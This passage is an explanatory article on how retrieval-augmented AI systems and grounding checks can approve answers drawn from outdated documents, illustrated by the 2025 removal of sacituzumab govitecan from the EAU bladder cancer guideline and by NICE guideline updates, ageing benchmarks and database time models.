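# Grounding checks and outdated documents: when a supported answer is no longer true

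## How AI systems answer from stored documents and check the result

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Many organisations connect such a model to a collection of documents, called the corpus, so that it can answer questions about medicines, tax rules or company policy from those documents and depend less on what it learned in training. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. One program fetches passages from the corpus and adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer. Often a second program, the grounding check, then tests whether the passages support each claim in the answer.

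Documents go out of date. A corpus can still contain the unchanged text of a guideline that its issuer withdrew last year, and an answer that copies it faithfully will pass the grounding check. Medicine is a good field for studying this problem because official advice changes and doctors act on it.

### Knowledge cutoffs and the case for retrieval

A model learns from text that its developer gathered up to some date, called its knowledge cutoff, and learns nothing more by itself after training. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* defines the cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026, has a cutoff of June 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026 for that model. Cheaper and older models have earlier cutoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic lists beside Fable 5.1, has a cutoff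 of February 2025. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a later date for Haiku 4.5, July 2025, because it reports when the training data ends rather than the end of the period the model's knowledge covers well.

A model's knowledge can also lack a single clear cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) distinguishes the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular resource extends. Its example is a person who takes tax advice from a model with a reported cutoff of 2023, when the model's knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. The study traced such gaps to old material in recent web crawls and to problems removing duplicate texts from the training data. Asking a model for its cutoff is not reliable either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared developers' dates with the models' own statements and with measured results.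 For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported April 2024, the model's own answer was September 2022, and the measurements showed breaks at September 2023 and March 2024.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and grouped the results by the year of the guideline. Accuracy also fell roughly linearly as the guidelines got newer, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One plausible reason, according to the study, is that established guidelines appear far more often in training text than recent ones. If so, a model can be weak on guidelines published well before its cutoff.

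Retraining can bring a model up to date, but it is slow and expensive, and retrieval offers an alternative. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that gave RAG its name. They joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 index, it named the 2016 leader 70% of the time. When they switched to the 2018 index without retraining the model, it named the 2018 leader 68% of the time.

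When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for the 2016 leaders with the newer index and 4% for the 2018 leaders with the older one. The experimenters wanted this result because it showed that the index controlled the answer. It also means that the system's knowledge was only as current as its index, so someone has to keep the index up to date. *Respecting Temporal-Causal Consistency* (2025) still recommends RAG because updating an index costs far less than retraining a model with billions of parameters.

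### Guidelines, recommendations and systematic reviews

A clinical guideline advises practitioners and patients on the right care for a given condition or situation. A public body or professional society writes it, following a set procedure. In the United Kingdom, the main issuer is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). NICE dates from 1999, and one of its first aims was to stop treatment from depending on where a patient lived. Its guidelines can run to more than a hundred pages.

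A guideline is made up of recommendations, which are short numbered instructions with conditions attached. Under recommendation 1.6.1 of NICE guideline NG158, for example, doctors should consider dissolving a blood clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh with a drug delivered through a catheter if the symptoms have lasted less than 14 days, the patient is in good functional condition and can expect to live a year or more, and the risk of bleeding is low. NICE could revise any one of these conditions and leave the rest unchanged. One guideline can therefore contain advice from different years, and some recommendations are marked with their own year. In the NICE guideline on thyroid disease, the advice to ask patients about biotin supplements is marked 2023.

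A recommendation usually rests on a systematic review, a study that gathers all the research on one defined question under search and selection rules fixed in advance. Another team could repeat it, unlike an expert's survey of the field. *GUIDE* (2026), which describes an AI system for updating guidelines, lays out the steps. Reviewers restate a clinical question as a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. They search the literature, screen the results in two rounds, extract data from the remaining studies and grade the quality of the evidence before anyone drafts a recommendation. A review can cover only the studies that existed at the time of the search, so the evidence is already somewhat older than the recommendation's publication date.

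### A RAG system over the NICE guidelines

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system that answers questions from this material. They downloaded 2,164 NICE documents on 16 July 2025 and kept the 300 general clinical guidelines, which average 9,611 words. (The two Lewises are different people.)

The program first split the guidelines into passages, or chunks, because a whole guideline is too long and covers too many subjects for a precise search, while a single sentence may be separated from the heading that gives it meaning. It cut the text at the main headings, then divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) into pieces that overlapped by 50 tokens. It merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens with the text next to them. This produced 10,195 chunks.

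Next, to build the index, an embedding model turned each chunk into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way, multiplies its vector by each chunk's vector, position by position, and adds up the products. A high total means a close match in meaning. Lewis, Thio and colleagues illustrate this with a question about catheter treatment for someone whose clot has caused symptoms for a month. The NG158 recommendation scores 0.95 against the question, and a passage on hormone replacement therapy scores 0.15. The high score reflects a shared topic, so the model still has to identify that a month exceeds the recommendation's 14-day limit when it reads the passage.

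Searching by meaning can miss rare terms such as drug names, so the system also runs an older keyword search called BM25, which gives more weight to rare words. To merge the two ranked lists, the system gives each chunk a score of w/(k + r) from each list and adds the two scores. Here r is the chunk's rank in the list, w is the list's weight, and k is a constant that reduces the advantage of the top ranks. A slower model, the reranker, then processes the question together with each of the 15 best chunks and sets their final order.

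The top ten chunks go into the language model's input with the question and instructions. The model may use only what the chunks contain, and if they contain nothing relevant, it must reply that it found no relevant NICE guideline.

The search ranked the right chunk first for 81% of the 7,901 test questions and in the top ten for 99.1%. These figures probably overstate the search's accuracy a little, because another language model wrote each question from the chunk that counted as the right answer, and people in a clinic ask vaguer questions.

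To test the answers, the researchers used seventy questions they had prepared by hand. Their main measure was faithfulness, the degree to which the source text supports an answer's claims. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34.8% from memory and 99.5% with the retrieved chunks. GPT-4.1 went from 59.6% to 99.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with a web search confined to the NICE website scored 88.3%, better than answering from memory but well below the results with the purpose-built index.

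Seven clinicians from the National Health Service also marked the answers that two of the models gave to the same seventy questions. They scored GPT-4.1 at 98.7% for accuracy and o4-mini at 96.6%. On average, each clinician judged one of GPT-4.1's answers and three of o4-mini's to be unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers left something out, such as part of the criteria for cancer screening. These omissions don't lower a faithfulness score, because every claim that did appear had support. The system also cannot verify what it retrieves, as Lewis, Thio and colleagues point out, so if a guideline contains an error, the answer will repeat it.

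### How a grounding check works

The faithfulness measure in that study is a grounding check that researchers ran after the fact. Cloud companies sell similar checks that run while the user waits. The system splits the answer into claims, tests each one against the passages, combines the results into a score, and acts on the score.

A grounding check tests for entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that applies this standard strictly. The developer sends an answer and up to 200 reference texts, which Google calls facts. The service treats each sentence of the answer as one claim, and the facts must entail the whole sentence. In the documentation's example, "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975" counts as ungrounded because the year is wrong, even though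 the names are right. Sentences that assert nothing, such as "Here is what I found", are exempt.

The service returns the passages that support each claim, together with an overall support score between 0 and 1. The score is roughly

support score ≈ grounded claims ÷ claims that need checking

and Google's own examples fit this. Given two short texts about the film *Titanic*, an answer that named James Cameron as director and 1997 as the year of release scored 0.99. An answer that named Cameron correctly and then gave the stars as Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet scored 0.54, close to one claim in two. Winslet did star in the film, but the second sentence earned nothing for being half right.

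A reference text can also have labels, such as an author or title, which the service takes into account. For example, a text labeled "Wikipedia" that says Toronto is the capital of Ontario supports the claim that Wikipedia names Toronto as the capital more strongly than the claim that the Government of Ontario does.

The check takes under half a second, fast enough to run on every chatbot reply. The citation threshold sets how strong the support for a claim must be before the service cites a passage for it. The default is 0.6, and a higher value gives fewer but stronger citations. Google Cloud suggests using the threshold to filter out replies that probably contain invented claims.

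Amazon's version is more explicit about the last step, acting on the score. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes two scores, one for grounding and one for relevance to the question. Suppose the source text gives the capitals of Britain and Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" fails on grounding, and "The capital of UK is London" fails on relevance although the source supports it. The developer sets a minimum for each score, such as 0.7, and chooses whether the system blocks a reply that falls short or only reports it. A higher minimum catches more invented claims but also more sound answers, so the developer has to judge which error is worse.

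These checks can also be wrong. In the NICE study, o4-mini's lowest faithfulness score was 0.857, which is consistent with six of seven claims being supported. The answer was correct, but the model acting as judge had misread the indentation of a list in the thyroid guideline and concluded that one blood test applied only to children. Even a judge that made no mistakes would only compare the answer with the passages, and its score would not show whether the passages were still true.

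### How to read a survival curve

How often that matters depends on how long a recommendation or finding lasts. Researchers estimate this with survival analysis, a method first used to study how long patients live. It can measure the time until any event, in this case an item becoming outdated.

A survival curve plots the share of items that are still valid against the time since they appeared. It starts at 100% and never rises. The curve is steep at ages when many items become invalid, and the median lifetime is the age at which it first reaches 50%.

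Some items leave the study while still valid. If a recommendation was two years old and still valid when the researchers stopped tracking it, it lasted at least two years, but its full lifespan is unknown. Statisticians call such an item censored. They usually handle censoring with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each item only while it is under observation. Each time items fail, the estimator multiplies the survival curve by 1 − d/n, where n is the number of items under observation just before and d is the number that fail.

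Take ten invented recommendations, two of which leave the study, still valid, at the end of year 2:

| Year | Under observation | Become outdated | Share still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.90 × 6/7 = 0.77 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 0.77 × 4/6 = 0.51 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.51 × 3/4 = 0.39 |

The median lifetime is six years, and the estimated survival rate at year 3 is 77%. Counting the two missing items as survivors would have raised that estimate to 80%, and leaving them out would have lowered it to 75%. With real data, where most items may be censored, the gap between these methods can be very large.

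The right-hand end of a curve is less reliable because few items remain there, so a single failure moves the line a long way. In the table, one failure at year 6 removes a quarter of what was left. The curve also depends on what the researchers counted as the event. A curve that drops when new evidence contradicts a recommendation will usually fall sooner than one that drops when the issuer changes the recommendation.

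## What a grounding check shows and what it leaves open

A change to a European cancer guideline in 2025 illustrates how an answer can pass a grounding check and still be wrong.

### The sacituzumab govitecan case

The European Association of Urology (EAU) publishes a guideline on bladder cancer that has grown into the bladder muscle or spread further. *EAU Guidelines on Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (Witjes, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) gave the weak recommendation "Consider antibody drug conjugate sacituzumab govitecan" for some patients whose cancer had progressed after earlier drug treatment. An antibody–drug conjugate is an antibody that carries a cell poison to the tumour.

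The drug already had conditional US approval for urothelial cancer, the most common form of bladder cancer. According to the FDA (2021), the US drug regulator, the approval was based on a trial with no comparison group, in which tumours responded in 27.7% of 112 patients. Continued approval could depend on a second trial confirming that patients benefited. That trial, TROPiCS-04, compared the drug with chemotherapy in 711 patients and missed its survival target. The review *Current Landscape and Evolving Role of Targeted Agents in Urothelial Carcinoma* reports that median survival was 10.3 months with the drug and 9.0 months with chemotherapy, and that severe side effects occurred in 67% of patients on the drug and 35% of those on chemotherapy.

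On 18 October 2024 the manufacturer, Gilead (2024), announced that it would withdraw sacituzumab govitecan's US approval for this cancer, and the FDA made the withdrawal final on 22 November. The EAU removed the drug from its next edition, in March 2025, and EAU's *Muscle-invasive and Metastatic Bladder Cancer* (2025) cites the withdrawal as the reason. The same edition added another antibody–drug conjugate, trastuzumab deruxtecan, for tumours with high levels of the protein HER2 (van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues, 2025). The March 2026 edition still includes trastuzumab deruxtecan and omits sacituzumab govitecan (van der Heijden, Bruins and colleagues, 2026).

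Suppose a patient's urothelial cancer has spread and has progressed after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. The first choice in all three editions of the EAU guideline is the antibody–drug conjugate enfortumab vedotin, but this patient cannot take it. The doctor asks the hospital's AI system which other antibody–drug conjugate the guideline lists. In 2024 the right answer was sacituzumab govitecan. Since March 2025 it has been trastuzumab deruxtecan, provided the tumour's HER2 level is high.

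### Support and truth

Documents D support an answer a, written S(a, D), if they entail every claim in a. An answer a is true at time t, written T(a, t), if every claim in a holds at t. For the doctor's question, the edition in force at t determines whether the answer is true.

S(a, D) doesn't depend on time, so it has the same value in 2024 and in 2026 as long as nobody edits the stored text. T(a, t) doesn't depend on the documents and can change in a day. The date of the change also depends on the question. If the doctor had asked whether the drug prolongs life, the 2024 edition would have been a poor guide even while it was in force. Gilead (2024) announced on 30 May 2024, weeks after that edition came out, that it would discuss the trial's results with the FDA.

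The 2024 edition supports the claim "In April 2024 the EAU guideline listed sacituzumab govitecan", and because the claim includes a date, it will stay true even if the guideline changes. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the guideline lists now.

An answer can be supported or unsupported, and true or false, which gives four combinations. The examples below use the 2024 edition as D and December 2026 as t.

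| | True in December 2026 | False in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **The 2024 edition supports it** | The guideline recommends enfortumab vedotin after platinum chemotherapy and immunotherapy. | The guideline suggests considering sacituzumab govitecan. |
| **The 2024 edition does not support it** | The guideline lists trastuzumab deruxtecan for tumours with high HER2. | Sacituzumab govitecan prolonged survival by almost four months compared with chemotherapy. |

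A grounding check that made no mistakes would pass both answers in the top row and block both in the bottom row. Its results would therefore be right for enfortumab vedotin and the four-month claim, and wrong for the other two answers.

The four-month claim is the kind of error that developers buy grounding checks to catch. The full text of the guideline (EAU, 2024) gives a survival gain of almost four months for enfortumab vedotin, and the section on sacituzumab govitecan follows directly after, so a model could easily attach the figure to the wrong drug. A busy reader could easily miss the mistake, but a check that compares the claim with the passages should find it. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024) reports that the company's safeguards filter out over 75% of invented responses when a system answers from retrieved text or summarises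 it, but does not describe the test behind that figure. If a check also cites its evidence, developers can use the citation to find the passage that needs correcting when a supported answer turns out to be wrong.

Some researchers already score support and correctness separately. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave sixteen model configurations a data summary of a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and asked questions about the area. Each claim in the answers received two labels, one for its source (the summary or the model's training) and one for its correctness. A claim's source is not quite the same as its support, because a model can draw on the summary and misread it. But Perez used two labels because faithfulness to supplied text "is distinct from correctness about the world", and that reason also applies to grounding checks.

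### How the old answer passes

Suppose the hospital's corpus still contains the 2024 edition and no later one. The doctor's question then goes through these steps:

1. The search fetches the guideline's table of recommendations and its section on sacituzumab govitecan. Both match the question closely.
2. The model writes three sentences. The EAU guideline suggests considering sacituzumab govitecan. In a trial of 113 previously treated patients, 27% responded. The drug has accelerated FDA approval for this use.
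3. The check finds support for every sentence. The table supports the first claim almost word for word, and the section on the drug supports the other two.
4. Three supported claims out of three give a score of about 1. The system shows the answer to the doctor, with citations.

The first and third claims are now false, even though nothing has malfunctioned. The second is still true because it reports the result of a past trial, and it makes the answer more convincing.

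*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same drug to illustrate the danger of outdated medical knowledge. It describes a model that recalls the early response rate and the 2024 recommendation but leaves out the failed trial and the withdrawal. A patient could then suffer severe diarrhoea or a dangerous loss of white blood cells without a confirmed survival benefit, and could miss a better treatment or a clinical trial. The paper is concerned with models whose own knowledge is out of date, but a retrieval system with an old corpus could give the same advice with a citation for every sentence.

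### How the current answer fails

Suppose the model learned about the 2026 edition in training and gives the current answer, trastuzumab deruxtecan for a tumour with high HER2. The 2024 recommendations do not include that drug, so the claim is unsupported and scores close to zero. Under AWS's definition, a grounded response "does not contain new information beyond the reference source", and this response is all new information. The system blocks it and shows the doctor a preset message.

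The check would treat an invented drug name the same way. It cannot distinguish newer knowledge from invention, because the documents contain neither.

In other cases, the old text directly contradicts the current answer. In the 2024 edition, Witjes and colleagues advised doctors to offer immunotherapy before bladder surgery only in clinical trials, and rated that advice strong. In the 2026 edition, van der Heijden and colleagues recommend the immunotherapy drug durvalumab together with chemotherapy, before and after surgery, for patients who can tolerate both, and also rate this recommendation strong. An answer based on the 2026 recommendation would conflict with the 2024 passages, so blocking it would be justified under the check.

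Blocking unsupported answers is still a sensible default in a hospital, because what a model learned in training can be wrong and staff cannot trace it to a source. But the check also limits the system to the 2024 edition, even when the model has learned the newer advice.

### Relevance, sufficiency, authority and currency

Support is one of several properties that a good answer needs, and an answer can have it while lacking any of the others.

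AWS scores relevance separately from grounding. A statement can be fully supported and still answer a different question, as in AWS's example about the capital of Japan.

Sufficiency means that the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question properly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Teaching Nemotron Greek*, built a test of 4,946 questions from Greek Wikipedia and made a quarter of them unanswerable from the passages supplied, to see whether a model would decline to answer. Missing information is harder to notice when a passage looks complete. The FDA page on sacituzumab govitecan now opens with a notice that the drug's approval for urothelial cancer was withdrawn, but the 2021 announcement below it still describes that use as approved. Gilead's press release about the withdrawal also lists urothelial cancer among the drug's approved uses, in the standard product information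 further down. A system that cuts these pages into chunks could retrieve only the lower part. That chunk would support the claim that the drug is approved for urothelial cancer, although the page as a whole refutes it.

A source has authority on a question if it is in a position to settle it. The EAU can settle what its own guideline recommends, but not what is approved in the United States, which the FDA decides. In explaining its 2025 changes, the EAU wrote that the manufacturer had withdrawn FDA approval "for this product". Gilead had withdrawn it only for urothelial cancer, and the approvals for breast cancer remained. An answer that repeated the EAU's wording would be fully supported, but wrong from the day the EAU published it. Labels naming the source are of limited help. Google Cloud describes them as user-defined, so their accuracy depends on whoever entered them.

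Currency means that the source still applies at the time of the question. The old answer about sacituzumab govitecan is relevant, the table of recommendations is sufficient to answer the question, and the EAU is the right authority on its own guideline. The answer fails only on currency, because its validity interval (the period in which a statement applies) ended when the March 2025 edition of the guideline replaced the earlier one. AWS's two scores, for grounding and relevance, do not measure currency.

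### A measured parallel: test sets that age

Measuring this problem directly would require a large set of grounded answers and the current correct answer to each question. A study of ageing test sets measures a similar problem. Developers test a model's factual accuracy with fixed lists of questions and answers, and these answers can go out of date just as a stored guideline can. One such list, from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India loses a point.

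Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used test sets published between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change over time and used an automated search of Wikipedia and the wider web to find the answers as of July 2025. They then put the questions to eight language models from 2023 and 2024. Each question now had three answers: the one in the answer key (y), the model's (ŷ) and the current one (y*). The study compared them with three measures:

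| Measure | Share of time-sensitive questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset Drift Score | y ≠ y* | 24% to 64%, depending on the test set |
| Evaluation Misleading Rate | ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y | 8% to 24%, depending on the model and test set |
| Temporal Alignment Gap | share with ŷ = y*, minus share with ŷ = y | Positive in 70% of cases |

The answer key corresponds to the old guideline. The drift score is the share of the key that no longer holds. The misleading rate counts current answers that are wrong according to the key, as trastuzumab deruxtecan is according to the 2024 edition. A positive gap means that a model's answers match the present-day answers more often than they match the key. GPT-4o-mini, one of the stronger models in the study, had misleading rates between 17% and 24%, among the highest. High rates make sense for a stronger model, because a model has to give the current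 answer before that answer can be marked wrong under an old key.

These percentages cover only questions whose answers can change, so the share for a whole test set would be lower. Some of the measured drift is error. People checked a sample of 105 search results and found that about 90% accurately reflected the evidence. The highest drift score, 64%, is for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Random answers would disagree with the key only half the time, so part of that figure probably comes from the way the study found or matched the answers. Older test sets don't always show more drift. Natural Questions, from 2019, has a lower score than SelfAware, from 2023. The figures are good evidence that answer keys go out of date and reject correct answers, but weaker evidence of how fast this happens.

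BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, so it is the closest of the five to a retrieval system. When one model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given the passage, its gap fell from +2.7 to −12.2 percentage points because the old text shifted its answers towards the old answer key.

The same thing can happen with medical test sets. Huang and colleagues trained a small model on recent guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centres, then tested it on questions based on the network's 2024 guidelines. Its score rose from 63.1% to 82.1% on liver cancer questions, where the advice had not changed, but fell from 32.7% to 23.2% on lung cancer questions, where much of the answer key was out of date. For one type of lung cancer with a HER2 mutation, for example, the key accepts only standard drug treatment, while the newer guideline adds a targeted drug called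 zongertinib. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 82.1% on the same lung cancer questions, but it is impossible to tell from that score alone whether the model is good at lung cancer or has merely learned the 2024 advice well.

### The argument in steps

The case against treating a passed check as proof of a current answer runs as follows:

1. The result of a grounding check depends only on the answer, the passages and, in some versions, the question.
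2. When an issuer changes a guideline or a regulator withdraws an approval, the stored passages stay the same until someone replaces them.
3. The check therefore gives the same result for the same answer before and after the change.
4. Some changes make a supported answer false, as the March 2025 edition did for sacituzumab govitecan. Others make an unsupported answer true, as the same edition did for trastuzumab deruxtecan.
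5. So a pass does not show that an answer is true now, and a failure does not show that it is false.
6. A correct pass does show that the answer is true now if the passages are still true now. In symbols, if S(a, D) holds and everything in D is true at t, then T(a, t) holds.
7. The check does not test whether the passages are still true, so someone has to establish that in another way.

Step 1 is the easiest to dispute. A very strict check might take dates into account, because a document from April 2024 does not entail anything about December 2026. Such a check would also reject the correct answer about enfortumab vedotin and almost every other answer in the present tense, since every document is older than the question it helps to answer. A usable check has to treat the passages as if they still applied, which is the condition in step 6.

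The checker may also be a language model that learned about the withdrawal in training and could use that knowledge to reject the old answer. It would then be testing the answer against its own knowledge as well as the passages. This might be useful, but it would not catch changes the model had not learned about, including any after its knowledge cutoff.

### Did grounding ever mean truth?

An engineer might reply that grounding was only meant to describe agreement with a source, and that a spelling checker is no worse for passing a false sentence that is correctly spelled. AWS's definition supports this. It describes a grounded response as "factually correct based on the information provided in the reference source", which limits correctness to what the source says.

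In the demonstration in the same announcement, AWS drops this limit and calls a supported answer about bank fees "factually correct" without mentioning the source. It then asks about the transaction charge on a credit card. The source, a short list of fees, gives only a late-payment charge for credit cards, and AWS calls the model's response "factually incorrect". The response was unsupported, but because the list gives no transaction charge, it doesn't rule out that the response was right. Blocking the response is reasonable, but calling it false confuses the two cells in the bottom row of the table of combinations.

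Google Cloud's wording is similarly mixed. The support score measures only agreement with the reference texts. But Google calls those texts "facts" whatever they contain, and in one place says the score indicates "the overall accuracy of the response". By that description, the answer recommending sacituzumab govitecan would be almost perfectly accurate.

So the engineer is right about the definition, and the two companies are partly to blame if customers read more into it. The wording also affects how developers set up a check. AWS suggests that a customer-facing finance application may need a high threshold because it has little tolerance for inaccurate content. A hospital that set a high threshold for the same reason would catch more invented claims, but its check would still pass the old answer about sacituzumab govitecan, because the 2024 edition supports every sentence. Neither company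 warns in its description of the check that a reference text can go out of date.

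## The different ways a document becomes outdated

In the sacituzumab govitecan case, the EAU had published a new edition and the hospital still had the old one. Downloading the new edition would have solved the problem, but documents also go out of date in ways that downloading the latest edition does not fix.

### Five cases

Copy lag is the time between a change at the source and its appearance in the corpus. In November 2020 NICE published a guideline on acute coronary syndromes, meaning heart attacks and closely related emergencies. NICE's *Update information* (2020) records that in December 2021 it changed recommendation 1.3.7 so that doctors could test for diabetes with either of two blood tests. If a hospital downloaded the guideline in mid-2021 and never updated its copy, it would still have the earlier wording, and nothing in the copy would show that the wording had changed. Whoever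 runs the corpus has to compare the copy with NICE's website, which lists such changes by month, because the doctor sees only the answer.

If the hospital downloads the new version and keeps the old one, a search by meaning will usually find both, since they cover the same subject in nearly the same words. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) gives the example of two notes, one placing a service on port 8000 and a later one placing it on port 8080. In Yadav's test, 22 pairs of contradictory statements had an average similarity of 0.81, and 32 pairs that repeated the same fact averaged 0.80, so similarity could not distinguish a replacement from a repetition. The sample is small and Yadav's company makes software for this problem, but the explanation that changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does is plausible. This case is still easier to notice than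 copy lag because both versions are in the corpus. A program can detect the conflict, and dates or version numbers can settle it if they were kept when the text was split into chunks.

An issuer can also withdraw a document without replacing it. A search for a newer version then finds nothing, so the withdrawn document can look like the latest one. NICE's *Acute coronary syndromes* (2020) states that all NICE guidance "may be updated or withdrawn". The equivalent for a scientific paper is a retraction, a journal's notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. The issuer or journal publishes a notice, but copies made earlier don't include it.

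Sometimes even the newest official document is behind the evidence. Issuer lag is the time between decisive new evidence and the official document that takes account of it. For the EAU guideline, the lag was about ten months, from the news in May 2024 that the confirmatory trial had failed until the March 2025 edition. Every date and version number in a hospital's corpus could have been correct during that time. Specialists who follow the trials can notice the problem, and so can the issuer, but the evidence is scattered across journals and congress reports. Someone also has to judge whether a new trial is large and sound enough to overturn the advice.

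Finally, an issuer may replace only part of a document. NICE's 2020 guideline updated six earlier documents, published between 2003 and 2013, and took over a seventh, from October 2011, unchanged. NICE marks recommendations that followed a new review of the evidence "[2020]", and marks some that it edited without a new review "[2007, amended 2020]". The year in a label doesn't always date the wording. In NICE's *Chronic heart failure* (2025), a draft update, "[2025]" marks every recommendation whose evidence NICE had reviewed, even if the text stayed the same. Grey shading marks recommendations whose evidence NICE had not reviewed, including some it had reworded. A single "current" or "outdated" mark on the whole file would therefore be wrong for some of its contents. A reader who knows the system can work out the status of each recommendation, but a program can do so only if it keeps each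 label attached to its recommendation.

### Four dates

At least four dates matter for telling these cases apart. The publication date is the day the issuer released the document. The effective date is the day a rule begins to apply, and the end date is the day it stops. The validity interval runs from the effective date to the end date. The storage date is the day a system saved its copy.

The date a change is announced often differs from the date it takes effect. For example, sacituzumab govitecan's US approval for urothelial cancer remained in effect for five weeks after Gilead announced the withdrawal. A tax rule that a government publishes in autumn may not apply until January.

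The end date is the hardest to find, because the issuer rarely knows it when writing the document. The EAU's advice in its 2024 edition applied until March 2025, but the edition could not have included this date. The date appears later, in another document, so a program that reads only the stored file will not find it. The storage date is the easiest to get, since a computer records it automatically, but it can mislead. If someone uploads the 2024 edition again in December 2026, it will look like the newest file in the corpus.

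### Why databases keep two kinds of time

Database designers faced this problem long before language models existed. They separate valid time, the period in which a fact holds in the world, from recorded time, the period in which the database contains it. Yadav writes that Snodgrass and Ahn formally set out this distinction in 1985, and that the 2011 standard for SQL, the main language for querying databases, included both kinds of time.

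The software writer Martin Fowler illustrates the difference with a payroll example. In the version on Dataversity, a site about data management, an employee earns $100 a day from 1 January, and the company runs its payroll on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. Dataversity's version also includes a later correction, made in the company's records on 1 April, because the new rate was really $250.

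| Entry made | Daily rate | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| By 25 February | $100 | 1 January |
| 15 March | $211 | 15 February |
| 1 April | $250 | 15 February |

The company's records have shown three different pay rates for 25 February. On the day itself they showed $100, on 20 March they showed $211, and since 1 April they have shown $250. The last figure is what the employee should have earned, while the first explains the cheque the company wrote. Fowler points out in *Temporal Patterns* that the tax authorities might ask about it, and a company that had overwritten the old rate could not answer them.

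A hospital needs to track both valid time and recorded time. Suppose it loaded the March 2025 EAU edition on 1 June 2025, and a patient received sacituzumab govitecan in April on the AI system's advice. Investigators would want to know what the guideline recommended in April (valid time) and what the system had in its corpus then (recorded time). The March 2025 edition was in force, but the system still had an earlier one. The delay between March and June is the copy lag.

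The two kinds of time also distinguish a withdrawal from a retraction. Withdrawing a guideline usually makes it invalid only from that day on. A retraction is more like the payroll entry of 1 April, because it changes what people accept about the past. They now accept that the finding was unreliable all along, although doctors had reason to trust it at the time.

### Why the newest document is not always the valid one

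One problem with having a retrieval system prefer the newest document is that old documents can still be right. The 2011 advice that NICE kept was nine years old when NICE reissued it, and a filter that removed everything older than five years would have deleted the original while its content was still in force. *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* (Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues, 2001) raised a similar objection to fixed review dates, which waste money on early reviews in slow-moving fields and let guidelines go out of date before their review in fast-moving ones.

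Answering questions about the past requires old documents. A court that asks whether a doctor followed the EAU guideline in July 2024 needs the 2024 edition, not the current one. Hospitals therefore have reason to keep old editions, but mixing them with current ones can make answers less accurate. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) asked a small language model 130 questions about the current state of some software. The model scored 95.4% when its input contained only current values and 84.6% when the input also included outdated ones.

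Rules that lapse and return are even harder to track. Suppose a hospital requires masks on its wards, then drops the requirement, and later a document requiring masks enters the corpus again. The hospital may have restored the rule, or someone may have uploaded the old policy a second time. Yadav proves that a program cannot distinguish these situations if it receives only the subject, the values and the order in which they arrived. Its input is the same in both (masks, no masks, masks), so it must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. A better model would not help, because the input lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

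Yadav also gave a memory system 130 old statements about software and then the 130 statements that replaced them. The system answered 98.5% of questions about the current values correctly. When Yadav fed in the old statements again, accuracy fell to 10.8%, because the system treated the statements it received last as the most recent changes. A rule against restoring any replaced value brought accuracy back to 97.7%. Yadav designed the experiment to expose this fault and tested the rule on the same cases, so the figures don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. The rule would also fail whenever someone really did restore an old value. The system needs a trustworthy record of the change itself, such as a dated notice from the hospital that masks are compulsory again. The mask rule then has two validity intervals with a gap between them, which a single start date and end date can't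 represent.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Beta-blockers slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen. Doctors have prescribed them after heart attacks for nearly half a century, but recent trials have cast doubt on the practice for patients whose hearts still pump well. Doctors usually measure how well the heart pumps by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. An ejection fraction of 50% or more counts as preserved, and 40% to 49% as mildly reduced.

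The trials behind the practice date from before doctors routinely reopened blocked arteries and prescribed strong statins. Sensible Medicine's *When guidelines do not match the evidence* compares two trials to show how much has changed. In the older one, BHAT, 10% of the patients on placebo died within 2.1 years. In REDUCE-AMI, published in 2024, only 4.1% of the comparison group died in 3.5 years. Nobody has refuted the old trials, but patients and their treatment changed gradually, so there is no particular day when the old finding stopped applying.

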